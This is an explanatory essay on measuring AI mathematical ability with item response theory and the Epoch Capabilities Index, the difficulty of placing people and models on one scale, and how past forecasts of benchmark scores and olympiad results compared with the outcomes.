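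According to a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, longer tasks will probably be exponentially harder to build and time, and also less valid, partly because most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained. Self-containment is less of a problem in mathematics, where a conjecture that takes a year to prove may fit on one page. But timing people would still be very expensive. If three specialists each spent a month on each of 100 problems, at the $76 an hour that Soohak paid, their wages alone would come to about $3.8 million.

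It would be much cheaper to have mathematicians log their hours on problems they are already working on, and to give those problems to models before the proofs are public. First Proof already collects unpublished problems with their authors' estimates of difficulty. The logs would have to include unsuccessful attempts, because otherwise a problem that one person solved in a week and five others abandoned after a year would count as a week's work.

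## One ability scale for models and people

Paying mathematicians to be timed on long problems is expensive. Item response theory lets researchers estimate a problem's difficulty from cheaper data, a record of who solved it. Examiners use the theory to compare students who took different exams, and Epoch AI uses it to put AI models from different years on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If people were on that scale too, a forecaster could see how far a model's ability is from a mathematician's.

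### Capability, difficulty and slope

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

On a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, scores correspond to these capabilities:

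| Score | Capability |
|---|---|
| 27% | −1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 88% | +2 |
| 98% | +3.9 |

The step from 50% to 88% is twice as long as the step from 27% to 50%. The step from 88% to 98% covers only ten points but is almost as long as the 38-point step before it. With a slope of 1, the units are log-odds, as in METR's curve for time horizons.

The slope measures how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Test designers influence the slope when they choose questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a designer with 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test separates models finely but only within a narrow range of ability,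 whereas varying their difficulty widely covers a wide range with few questions at each level.

We can check the formula against mathematics results. If two tests have the same slope but one is harder, every model's log-odds should be lower on the harder test by the same amount. In *Putnam-like dataset summary*, Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025) marked six models' solutions to 96 new problems in the style of the Putnam competition and to the competition's real 2024 problems. The table gives average marks out of 10, and we treat them as percentages in the last column.

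| Model | New problems | Putnam 2024 | Drop in marks | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.7 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The first four models lost between 1.5 and 2.3 marks, but their log-odds all fell by nearly the same amount, as predicted. The other two did much worse on the real Putnam than the formula predicts. R1 often wrote only a sketch of a proof, which may have lost it more marks on harder problems. Some of the gap may also be chance, since a Putnam paper has only 12 problems.

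### Linking tests from different years

LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, scored 11% on GSM8K. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath in August 2025. These scores come from different tests, but GPT-4 can connect the two models because it shares a test with each. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 92% on GSM8K and 1% on a mock AIME, and GPT-5 at 87% on the same mock AIME.

Suppose both linking tests have a slope of 1. On GSM8K, the distance from LLaMA-7B to GPT-4 is

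ln(0.92/0.08) − ln(0.11/0.89) = 2.4 + 2.1 = 4.5.

On the mock AIME, GPT-5 is 1.9 + 4.6 = 6.5 units above GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's lead over LLaMA-7B puts GPT-5 11 units above LLaMA-7B, although no single test here measures that whole gap.

This link is weak because it depends on GPT-4's score of 1%. If GPT-4 had scored 2%, the second distance would have been 5.8 instead of 6.5. Other models don't help much, because only five in Epoch AI's list have scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, and none of them got more than 7% on the mock AIME. The real index has more connections because it uses dozens of tests, most of them outside mathematics, and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI keeps old, saturated tests such as GSM8K to extend the scale further back, according to a comment under its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*.

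Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes them at 130 and 150, so 0.84 old units became 20 new points, or about 24 points per unit. GPT-4's old value of 1.60 should then convert to about 125, and Epoch AI lists it at 125.7.

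The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues suggest using familiar models as a yardstick instead. For example, they estimate that OpenAI's o1-mini was about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

### What a Math-ECI of 170 means

A single capability number works best when models that do well on one kind of test also do well on the others, but many models don't fit this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash are one ECI point apart, but Claude scored 9% on the mock AIME and Gemini scored 31%. A very small Qwen coding model with an ECI of 85 scored 35% on GSM8K, about the same as Llama 2-13B, which scored 34% and has an ECI of 105. That 20-point ECI gap is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

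Epoch AI therefore also publishes a mathematics version, Math-ECI, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Math-ECI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model with a Math-ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, but less well on other tests.

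In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a record Math-ECI of 170 for GPT-6 Astra and a general ECI of 166. Claude Fable 5.1 was second on the general index with 164 but led Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering. This fits the pattern in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which found that Claude models had usually been weaker at mathematics than their general scores suggested. The gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both had a Math-ECI within one point of their general ECI.

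Math-ECI can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at other things. Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so its long-run trend mostly reproduces the general one. It can still show sudden jumps, or one developer's models catching up in mathematics.

Like time horizons, the scale becomes less reliable near the top of a test. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4. With a slope of 1, going from 39 correct answers to 40 raises the ability estimate by 0.7 units, seven times as much as going from 20 to 21. The general index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scores above 90% on nearly every test can't be placed on it until someone builds harder tests.

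### Adding people

At MIT, the average human team did about as well on FrontierMath problems as o4-mini, which has an ECI of about 142. This result would give the team an ECI of about 142 too, but the same team might get a very different number on another test. Epoch AI estimated how hard its tests are from the results of AI models, so the scale reflects difficulty for AI rather than for people.

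Placing people properly on the same scale as models requires both to answer the same problems, or at least enough shared problems to link their tests. Each shared problem must also be equally hard for people and models of the same ability. When it isn't, the problem shows what psychometricians call differential item functioning. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics test taken by native English speakers and by pupils still learning English. A wordy problem can be harder for the pupils learning English even when both groups are equally good at mathematics.

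Invented numbers show why this matters. A group of students and a model take a test with two kinds of problems.

| | Students | Model | Model's lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculations | 30% | 90% | +3.0 |
| Short problems that need one clever idea | 70% | 20% | −2.2 |
| Equal mix of both | 50% | 55% | +0.2 |

The model is far above the students, far below them or about level with them, depending on the mix of problems. Collecting more problems of both kinds would make each row more precise, but we still would not know which row to use.

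To look for this effect, researchers compare how people and models of the same estimated ability do on each problem. If only a few problems are harder for one group than for the other, researchers can remove them and use the rest as anchors for the common scale. This works well when those problems are just badly worded. But if the model's ability is uneven, removing them hides that. And if nearly every problem is harder for one group, there are no anchors left.

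Many questions can change in difficulty when a test is translated, even when only AI models take it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, were for language models in different languages. Relative to English, 21% of the questions functioned differently in Spanish and 69% in Swahili. The difference between how people and language models do mathematics is presumably larger than the difference between English and Spanish.

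### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

Competition problems rated harder for people also tend to be harder for language models, but the agreement is only moderate. *RIDE* (2025) found a rank correlation of −0.52 between models' accuracy and difficulty ratings based on a scale meant for human contestants. The ratings therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in how the problems rank by model accuracy. Researchers sometimes use a language model to assign these ratings, so the agreement with actual contestants could be higher or lower.

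Bieganowski and colleagues wrote their 96 problems to get harder from level 1 to level 6, as in a real Putnam session. The six models scored lowest on levels 5 and 6, but did better on level 4 than on level 3 (p = 0.02). One explanation is that problem-setters overestimate the difficulty of problems that need long calculations or a lot of knowledge, which are both strengths of models.

This reversal is weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than it seems. Bieganowski and colleagues see the same reversal in human results from the real Putnam, and recommend treating levels 3 and 4 as one medium group. The problem-setters may have misjudged what people find hard. The p-value may also be too low. Each level has only 16 problems, and if the statistical test treated all 96 solutions at a level as independent, it ignored that six models attempted each problem.

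Averages can also hide differences between models and people on individual questions. On a physics test about reading graphs of motion, ChatGPT did about as well as students on six of seven learning objectives, according to *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023). But on many questions ChatGPT was almost always right or almost always wrong, while students' results were that extreme on far fewer.

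A cheaper approach is to use language models to predict what people will find hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play classrooms of pupils with different abilities and answer multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national American assessment. They then fitted an item response model to the simulated answers. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with real pupils' results at up to 0.75 in fourth grade, 0.76 in eighth grade and 0.82 in twelfth grade.

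Models that were weaker at mathematics made better predictions. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) similarly found that larger models tended to agree with each other about difficulty while diverging from students. They could not suppress their knowledge well enough to imitate someone who was struggling. If this continues, the models we most want to compare with people will be the least useful for estimating how hard problems are for people, and we will still need people to take the tests.

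### Starting from a human scale

Researchers can also calibrate a scale on people first and add the models afterwards. *Rating the Raters* (2026) did this for judgements about hate speech. It estimated the severity of each comment and the difficulty of each question from human ratings alone, then kept those values fixed while estimating how strict each language model was. Every model flagged hate speech more readily than the median human rater.

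A mathematics version would estimate the difficulty of each problem from the answers of thousands of pupils, and use the model's own answers to place it on the same scale as the pupils. The calculation would always produce a number, even if completely different problems were hard for the model. *Position* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to AI, calls it an error to treat such a number as a measurement of the human trait without first checking that the test works the same way for models.

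*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero and Martínez-Plumed, 2026) aims to calibrate a scale to the whole world population. Its levels are logarithmic and based on the share of people who would succeed. If the base were 10, one person in 100 could solve a level 2 problem and one in 1,000 a level 3 problem. The paper uses public results from several collections, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS.

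Nobody has tested a representative sample of the whole world on all these problems, so language models are used to extrapolate between groups with different demographic profiles. This assumes that the models have learned enough about human populations to do so, which is doubtful if strong models are bad at predicting what people find difficult. Like Math-IQ, the scale is also limited by the number of people in the world. With 8 billion people and a base of 10, even a problem that only one person alive can solve is just below level 10.

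A joint scale for research mathematics would need many mathematicians to attempt many of the same problems as the models. The MIT and Soohak experiments provide some data of this kind, but only from a few teams. Eight teams' results on 23 problems are far too few to reliably identify which problems are unusually hard for people.

### Does the scale have real distances?

Even if exactly the same problems were hard for people and models, we might know only who is better, not by how much. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that this is true of AI in general. The "y-axis" is the vertical axis of graphs of AI progress.

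In this argument, a test score, the tendency to score well that the test measures, and the ability we care about are three different things. Equal differences in score, for example in points on a Putnam paper, need not mean equal differences in ability, and scores alone don't determine how to convert one into the other.

Item response theory turns scores into capabilities, but the distances between those capabilities depend on the curve σ, which researchers chose in advance. On a straight line, the step from 27% to 50% is more than twice as long as the step from 88% to 98% (23 points against 10), but on the logistic curve the second step is almost twice as long as the first. As Lewis notes, Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve.

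Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem by itself. Most plausible curves produce similar graphs, and a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its position in the ranking. The deeper problem is that test designers build new tests to separate the current models. If they switch from a test with problems spread widely in difficulty to one with problems clustered near the current frontier, scores will rise faster even if ability keeps growing at the same rate.

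The slope in the ECI formula is meant to correct for this. This works only if every test's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. On every test, going from 22% to 37% must then represent about the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 94%. If each test's curve can have its own shape, we can stretch parts of the capability scale, redraw the curves to match, and fit the scores just as well. Only the order of the models stays the same.

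Lewis found that tests released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the new tests involve mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models that appeared around the same time. The change of tests could therefore explain some of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Lewis says the evidence for this is far from conclusive, because the index may have properly corrected for the steeper slopes.

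The size of an advance sometimes depends on the scale. In METR's time horizons, measured in minutes, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 25 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but measured in doublings it was only nine tenths as large. In Ho and colleagues' index, it was possibly twice as large. Ho and colleagues note that many people were less impressed by the step to GPT-5, and that their estimates for the older models were especially unreliable. All these measures rank GPT-5 above GPT-4 and GPT-4 above GPT-3.

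### Replies to the objection

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it doesn't claim that everything else we care about rises in proportion. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85. This is good evidence that the index measures something beyond performance on its own tests. It doesn't show that the distances between scores are right, because a somewhat stretched scale that ranks models in the same order could fit about as well, and we would still have to explain why the logarithm of human time is the right unit.

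Another reply is to count wins and losses, as in chess. In the Elo system, a player with a lead of d rating points is expected to win with probability

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. A draw counts as half a win. These distances have a clear meaning at every level, and the formula is the same as item response theory with equal slopes, except for the units.

We can try this on the olympiad, where people and machines answered the same problems. The best machine score in 2025 was 35, which beat 558 of the 630 contestants, tied with 46 and lost to 26. Counting a tie as half a win, this is a win rate of 92%, or a lead of about 430 rating points over a typical contestant. The best machine score in 2026 was full marks, which beat 659 of 666 contestants and tied with seven, for a win rate of 99.5% and a lead of about 910 rating points. This is a gain of about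 480 rating points in a year.

This measures how much more often the machine would beat contestants on such papers, not how much better it became at mathematics. If none of the contestants had got full marks in 2026, the machine's lead would have been infinite, even if its solutions had been the same. Lewis makes a similar point about chess engines. They never lose to people any more, partly because people make mistakes and engines don't, but nobody would call them infinitely better at chess.

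Test designers could also try to build tests with equal slopes, which would give item response theory the same clear unit as Elo. Lewis accepts that this is possible in principle, but the scale would still measure the odds of answering test questions correctly, and those odds could double without the model becoming twice as useful to a mathematician.

A reader of the essay replied that even temperature wasn't simple to measure. Thermometers based on different materials gave slightly different scales, and it took many years to settle on one. Lewis agrees that AI research might make similar progress, but points out that it doesn't yet have an equivalent of water's freezing and boiling points. Economic value has a unit that people care about, and Lewis considers it the least bad summary of AI in general. It is less useful in mathematics because few theorems have a price.

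Named milestones avoid the need for a unit. For example, a milestone could be a gold medal on a new olympiad paper under contest conditions, or a proof that referees consider publishable without major revisions. We can date each milestone without deciding how far apart they are. But someone has to choose them, preferably before a model reaches them, and we can't tell from a list of dates whether the next one is close.

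### If we trust only the order

Many useful questions need only the order of scores:

- Has a model passed a stated human score on the same test, under comparable conditions?
- Which of two models is better at a certain kind of problem?
- How far behind is one group of models, in months? In Epoch AI's list, an openly downloadable Qwen model got 91% on GSM8K in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4 got 92%.
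- How much has the cost of reaching a fixed score fallen?

The answers don't change if we stretch the scale, but they still depend on the tests, because a different mix of problems can change the ranking of models that are strong on some kinds of problems and weak on others.

We can't tell from the order alone whether progress is accelerating, whether one advance was larger than another, or whether AI is halfway to human level. We can still roughly compare advances that differ greatly in size. Almost everyone would agree that the step from failing school word problems to winning olympiad gold is larger than the step from 35 olympiad points to 36. It is much harder to compare advances of similar size, such as those between successive versions of a strong model.

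The choice of scale also affects forecasts of a test score. For the model that went from 30% to 50% in a year, a straight line in percentage points reaches 90% after two more years, while a straight line in log-odds takes about 2.6. The gap between the two forecasts grows from seven months at 90% to three years at 99%.

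## Extending the trend and checking old forecasts

A straight line and an S-curve through the same two scores can give dates months apart for when a model will reach 90%. Forecasters have been predicting AI test scores for years, and many of their target dates have passed. Most early forecasts for mathematics were far too low. Later ones were more accurate, and a few were too high.

### A line and an S-curve on Tier 4

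The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025 and 48% in May 2026. Suppose a forecaster had used only those two scores to predict the best score in September 2026.

A straight line assumes that the score rises by the same number of points every month. It had risen by 43 points in ten months, or 4.3 a month, so four months later it should be

48 + 4 × 4.3 ≈ 65%.

An S-curve is steepest in the middle and flattens out near 0% and 100%. The usual version is a straight line in log-odds. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94 and those of 48% are −0.08, a rise of 0.286 a month. Four more months bring them to

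−0.08 + 4 × 0.286 = 1.07,

which converts back to about 74%.

The reported score was 97.6%. The straight line would not have reached that until late April 2027, and the S-curve not until June 2027.

But Epoch AI had corrected the test in the meantime. The system that scored 48% on the original problems scored 75.6% on the corrected ones. Nobody knows what the best model of July 2025 would have scored on the corrected problems. If the correction had raised that model's score in the same proportion, the score would have risen from 5% to about 8%.

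| Edition | July 2025 | May 2026 | Line for September | S-curve for September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 48% | 65% | 74% |
| Corrected | 8% (estimate) | 75.6% | 103% | 93% |

With the corrected figures, both forecasts miss by only about five points, although the line predicts a score above 100%. The S-curve predicts 93%, or 38 of the 41 private problems, and GPT-6 Astra solved 40. So if the 8% is roughly right, most of the original miss came from faults in the old test that had kept scores down, and much less came from a sudden jump in ability. The test conditions may also have changed along with the problems. Nobody could have made the better forecast in May, because the corrected scores did not exist yet.

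AI went from solving hardly any of these problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months, which is remarkable whatever the curve. But we can't learn much about the curve from three scores. Both curves would fit two scores perfectly whether or not AI really improves that way, so only the third score tests them. We still can't tell which is better, because the S-curve came closer on the original figures and the two did about equally well on the corrected ones.

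The forecast also depends on the starting point. The 48% came from Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built around a model. A forecaster tracking models alone might have started from GPT-5.5 Pro's 39.6%, and would then have predicted 53% with the line and 64% with the S-curve.

People betting on the result did no better than the curves. In early May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market that uses play money, thought the best score at the end of the year would most likely be 60–70%. They gave a 16% chance to a score of at least 80%, and 4% to one of at least 90%. The corrected edition came out on 12 June, and by mid-June Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* showed a 98.9% chance of at least 80%. The first market's rules already said that an updated set of comparable difficulty would count, but the traders don't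 seem to have expected an update to change the scores so much.

### Extending the trend over training

Time doesn't make models better by itself, so some forecasters relate scores to what goes into training. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) used the scores of eight versions of GPT-3, from small to very large, to predict how well future models would do on various language tests. It measured training progress by the loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word of a text.

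1. He rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0% and the best possible performance as 100%.
2. He plotted them against the logarithm of each version's loss and fitted both straight lines and S-curves.
3. He used a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and the amount of training text, to predict the loss of larger models.
4. He read the predicted scores off the fitted curves.

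The third step is easiest to follow with the newer scaling law that Finnveden used in 2023. The part of the loss that better training can remove is

406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this is 0.074 + 0.148 = 0.22. With ten times as many of both, which takes about 100 times as much computation, it is 0.034 + 0.078 = 0.11. If a test score had risen by 12 points each time this loss halved, the straight-line fit would predict another 12 points.

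Finnveden had limited trust in both the straight-line and S-curve fits. Noisy data makes it hard to tell when an S-curve will bend before it does. He expected the lines to be too optimistic above 90% and the S-curves to be somewhat too pessimistic. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words didn't fit a line, because they stayed flat for the smaller versions and then rose sharply.

In 2023, Finnveden added Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 to his graphs. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 tests. GPT-4 did better than predicted on school science questions, worse on two tests of language understanding and as predicted on the fourth, so its average was on trend. This is some evidence for the method, but not much, because the four tests were already close to saturated. Finnveden had also expected GPT-4 to be somewhat above the trend, because OpenAI had better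 algorithms than it had for GPT-3 and had trained GPT-4 further after the main run.

The method also works reasonably well on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* used S-curves to predict average performance on a set of tests for models with ten times as much effective training. The predictions were off by 6 percentage points on average. They were less accurate further ahead, and forecasters could not predict much from low-scoring models alone, because scores can rise steeply after a flat start.

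When a hard mathematics test is new, the available models usually all score badly on it. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH. The next year, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with far fewer parameters, because its developers had changed how they trained it. Anyone who extends a curve fitted to old models assumes that new ones will be made in much the same way. Even if the curve is right, it gives only the amount of training needed for a score, so forecasting a date also requires predicting how fast training will grow.

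### Counting the problems that any model has solved

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated future progress on FrontierMath by counting the problems that any model had solved in any run. The best single run had solved 29% of Tiers 1 to 3, but models had solved 57% (165 of 290) at least once. A model that solves a problem once can produce the necessary ideas, so a later model will probably solve it reliably. This reasoning works because FrontierMath's answers are very hard to guess. On a multiple-choice test, a model that tries often enough would get every question right by luck.

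Epoch AI then estimated how high the 57% could go if it kept running the same models. Each time it doubled the number of GPT-5 runs, the share of problems solved at least once rose by less than it had with the previous doubling.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
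| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gain shrinks by about one point per doubling, so the next doubling should add about half a point and later ones nothing. Similar reasoning suggested that ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, had about 6 points left to gain. Epoch AI added both gains to the 57%, rounded up to 64%, and allowed another 6 points for all the other models. It considered the resulting 70% a generous upper limit because it had assumed that none of the new successes would overlap.

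Repeated failures can't prove that a model is unable to solve a problem. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

The faulty answer key was a bigger difficulty. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, which it considered cautious, but its 2026 review found errors in 42%. If models could never get credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score would have been 58%, almost exactly what they had already reached. The true maximum was higher, because not every error makes the accepted answer wrong, but errors in the test probably still explain much of the models' apparent limit.

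In the same article, Epoch AI projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026. It considered this plausible because, by its count, the models would mostly need to become more reliable on problems they had already solved. Scores came close to 90% in 2026, though on the corrected set. The 70% limit applied only to the models of October 2025, so these scores don't refute it, but they do show that the limits of current models are a poor guide to what will be possible a few months later.

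### Forecasts and outcomes

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released the MATH dataset, commissioned forecasts of the best score on it each June until 2025. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecast with the actual result. Alexander Wei, then Steinhardt's doctoral student, made his own forecast and later worked on OpenAI's olympiad model. He recalled the forecast when he announced the model's result, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, provides a final score to compare with Wei's forecast.

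*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records a bet between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, on whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) answered a similar question.

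Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses more recent forecasts from 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, reviewed her own predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Steinhardt's commissioned forecasters | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% |
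| 2021 | Wei | 30% on MATH by July 2025 | 94.8% by January 2025 |
| 2021–22 | Christiano | 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2021–22 | Yudkowsky | Over 16% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Experts in the tournament | 8.6% chance of the same | Gold in July 2025 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
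| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest survey | 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | AI clearly above 30–50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 80% chance that AI solves the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Full marks in July 2026 |

Steinhardt's forecasters were unlucky that the 50.3% result came out on the day their forecast was due, since a day later it would not have counted. But their forecasts for later years, 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, were also far too low. Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected more than half the problems to be solved by 2025, and Wei, who predicted 30%, thought everyone else was too optimistic.

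Steinhardt checked whether the error came from the forecasters or from the website, which limited how much uncertainty they could express. He looked at a separate forecast for 2026 that he had commissioned for around $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. That forecast had no such limits, yet the score AI reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of what the group expected for 2026.

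The next round went much better. In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted the score for June 2023 by listing the improvements he could foresee, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimating how many points each would add. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress. He was partly lucky, because he forgot one factor that raised the score and another that presumably lowered it: larger models would also be trained on more text, and the next record-holder might use less mathematical text than Minerva.

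Other people overestimated the 2023 score by more. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast was 76.3%, with only a quarter of the probability below 70.7%. The rules explain some of the error. The model that scored 69.6% gained about 10 points when a second model chose among its answers, but this version had used training data that the rules did not allow. A system that could write and run code reached 84.3% soon afterwards, but it would not have counted either, because contestants can't use calculators. Under looser rules, 76.3% would have been about right or too low.

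### What the olympiad bets can tell us

A single surprise is weak evidence about who forecasts well. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two. Christiano had said in advance that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if he won, which is the same amount on a logarithmic scale. Both thought the medal would probably not come in time.

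The tournament gives stronger evidence, because superforecasters also gave low probabilities to three other AI results, including 9.3% to the score that AI reached on MATH. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but these would be the chances of all four results only if the results were independent. The same advances in language models raised scores on all the tests, so someone who underestimated those advances would have got all four questions wrong.

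Across all 38 questions settled so far, most of them not about AI, superforecasters and experts had almost the same accuracy. Individual participants in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about slowly changing quantities and unlikely events that did not happen, so the result doesn't show that extending the trend would have worked for mathematics.

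Even insiders found the medal hard to foresee. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei recalls that a colleague asked him during his first week at OpenAI when a model would win gold. He thought it was "really unlikely in 2025". By early 2026, public expectations had risen, and Manifold's *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* gave a 62% chance of full marks that summer. One commenter on the market argued for a lower figure because AI had solved only two of First Proof's ten research problems. The commenter assumed that a system that fails at research will also fail at the hardest olympiad problems, but the results in July suggest otherwise.

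### When forecasts were right or too high

The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than one point, but most respondents made their forecasts after the best score had already jumped. It was 2% when the survey opened in late 2024, and OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored about 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of 413 respondents submitted their forecasts after this announcement. They had to predict a rise from 24% to 40% in a year, which is much smaller than a rise from 2% to 40%. Cotra submitted her forecast about a week before the announcement. FrontierMath was almost the only test in the survey on which her forecast was not too high.

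The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, using reasoning that would have worked well in mathematics. Some pointed out that developers worked hard on this test, and others that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI still finds these arguments broadly correct and is puzzled that the score stopped near 81%. It suggests that the models may have been unable to solve the remaining problems, or that the result was due to chance. OpenAI's later audit found many faulty test cases among the problems that models often failed, which may also explain why the score stopped rising.

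Epoch AI expected AI to clearly pass the human reference level by the end of 2025. Read literally, that forecast failed, because AI's score of 40.7% is in the middle of Epoch AI's 30% to 50% range for the human level. AI did pass the average team's score, which Epoch AI put at about 30%.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

A new training method can cause a jump in scores that couldn't be predicted from earlier scores. Minerva, a large language model trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50% in a single step. In the tournament's first stage, around the time Minerva came out, superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that AI would score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts considerably in the later stage, when some of them cited Steinhardt's report of how badly forecasters had done.

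Letting models reason for longer had a similar effect on FrontierMath. The benchmark was less than two months old when o3 raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Earlier models had spent far less time on each problem, so nobody could have predicted this jump from their scores. Epoch AI later measured o3's score at about 10%, which was still five times the previous record.

Developers also decide which abilities to work on. An interviewer from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, recalled that olympiad gold was already on the slides when Sam Altman pitched OpenAI to the firm in 2021. A forecaster who knew that a well-funded company had picked this goal had a reason to expect faster progress than the general trend suggested. But companies have many goals, and we hear more about the ones they reach.

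The choice of tests can also make progress look faster. Finnveden noted that researchers select tests that are suitably difficult for current models, and often remove questions that a model can already answer. A test on which every model will score zero for ten years is of little use, so most existing tests are ones where progress was close. A reader of Steinhardt's first review suggested using this selection effect to forecast, by checking how quickly scores rise after a test comes out. On LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That rise would have been a good guide to MATH, where the score went from 6.9% to 50.3% in about the same time, and to Tier 4.

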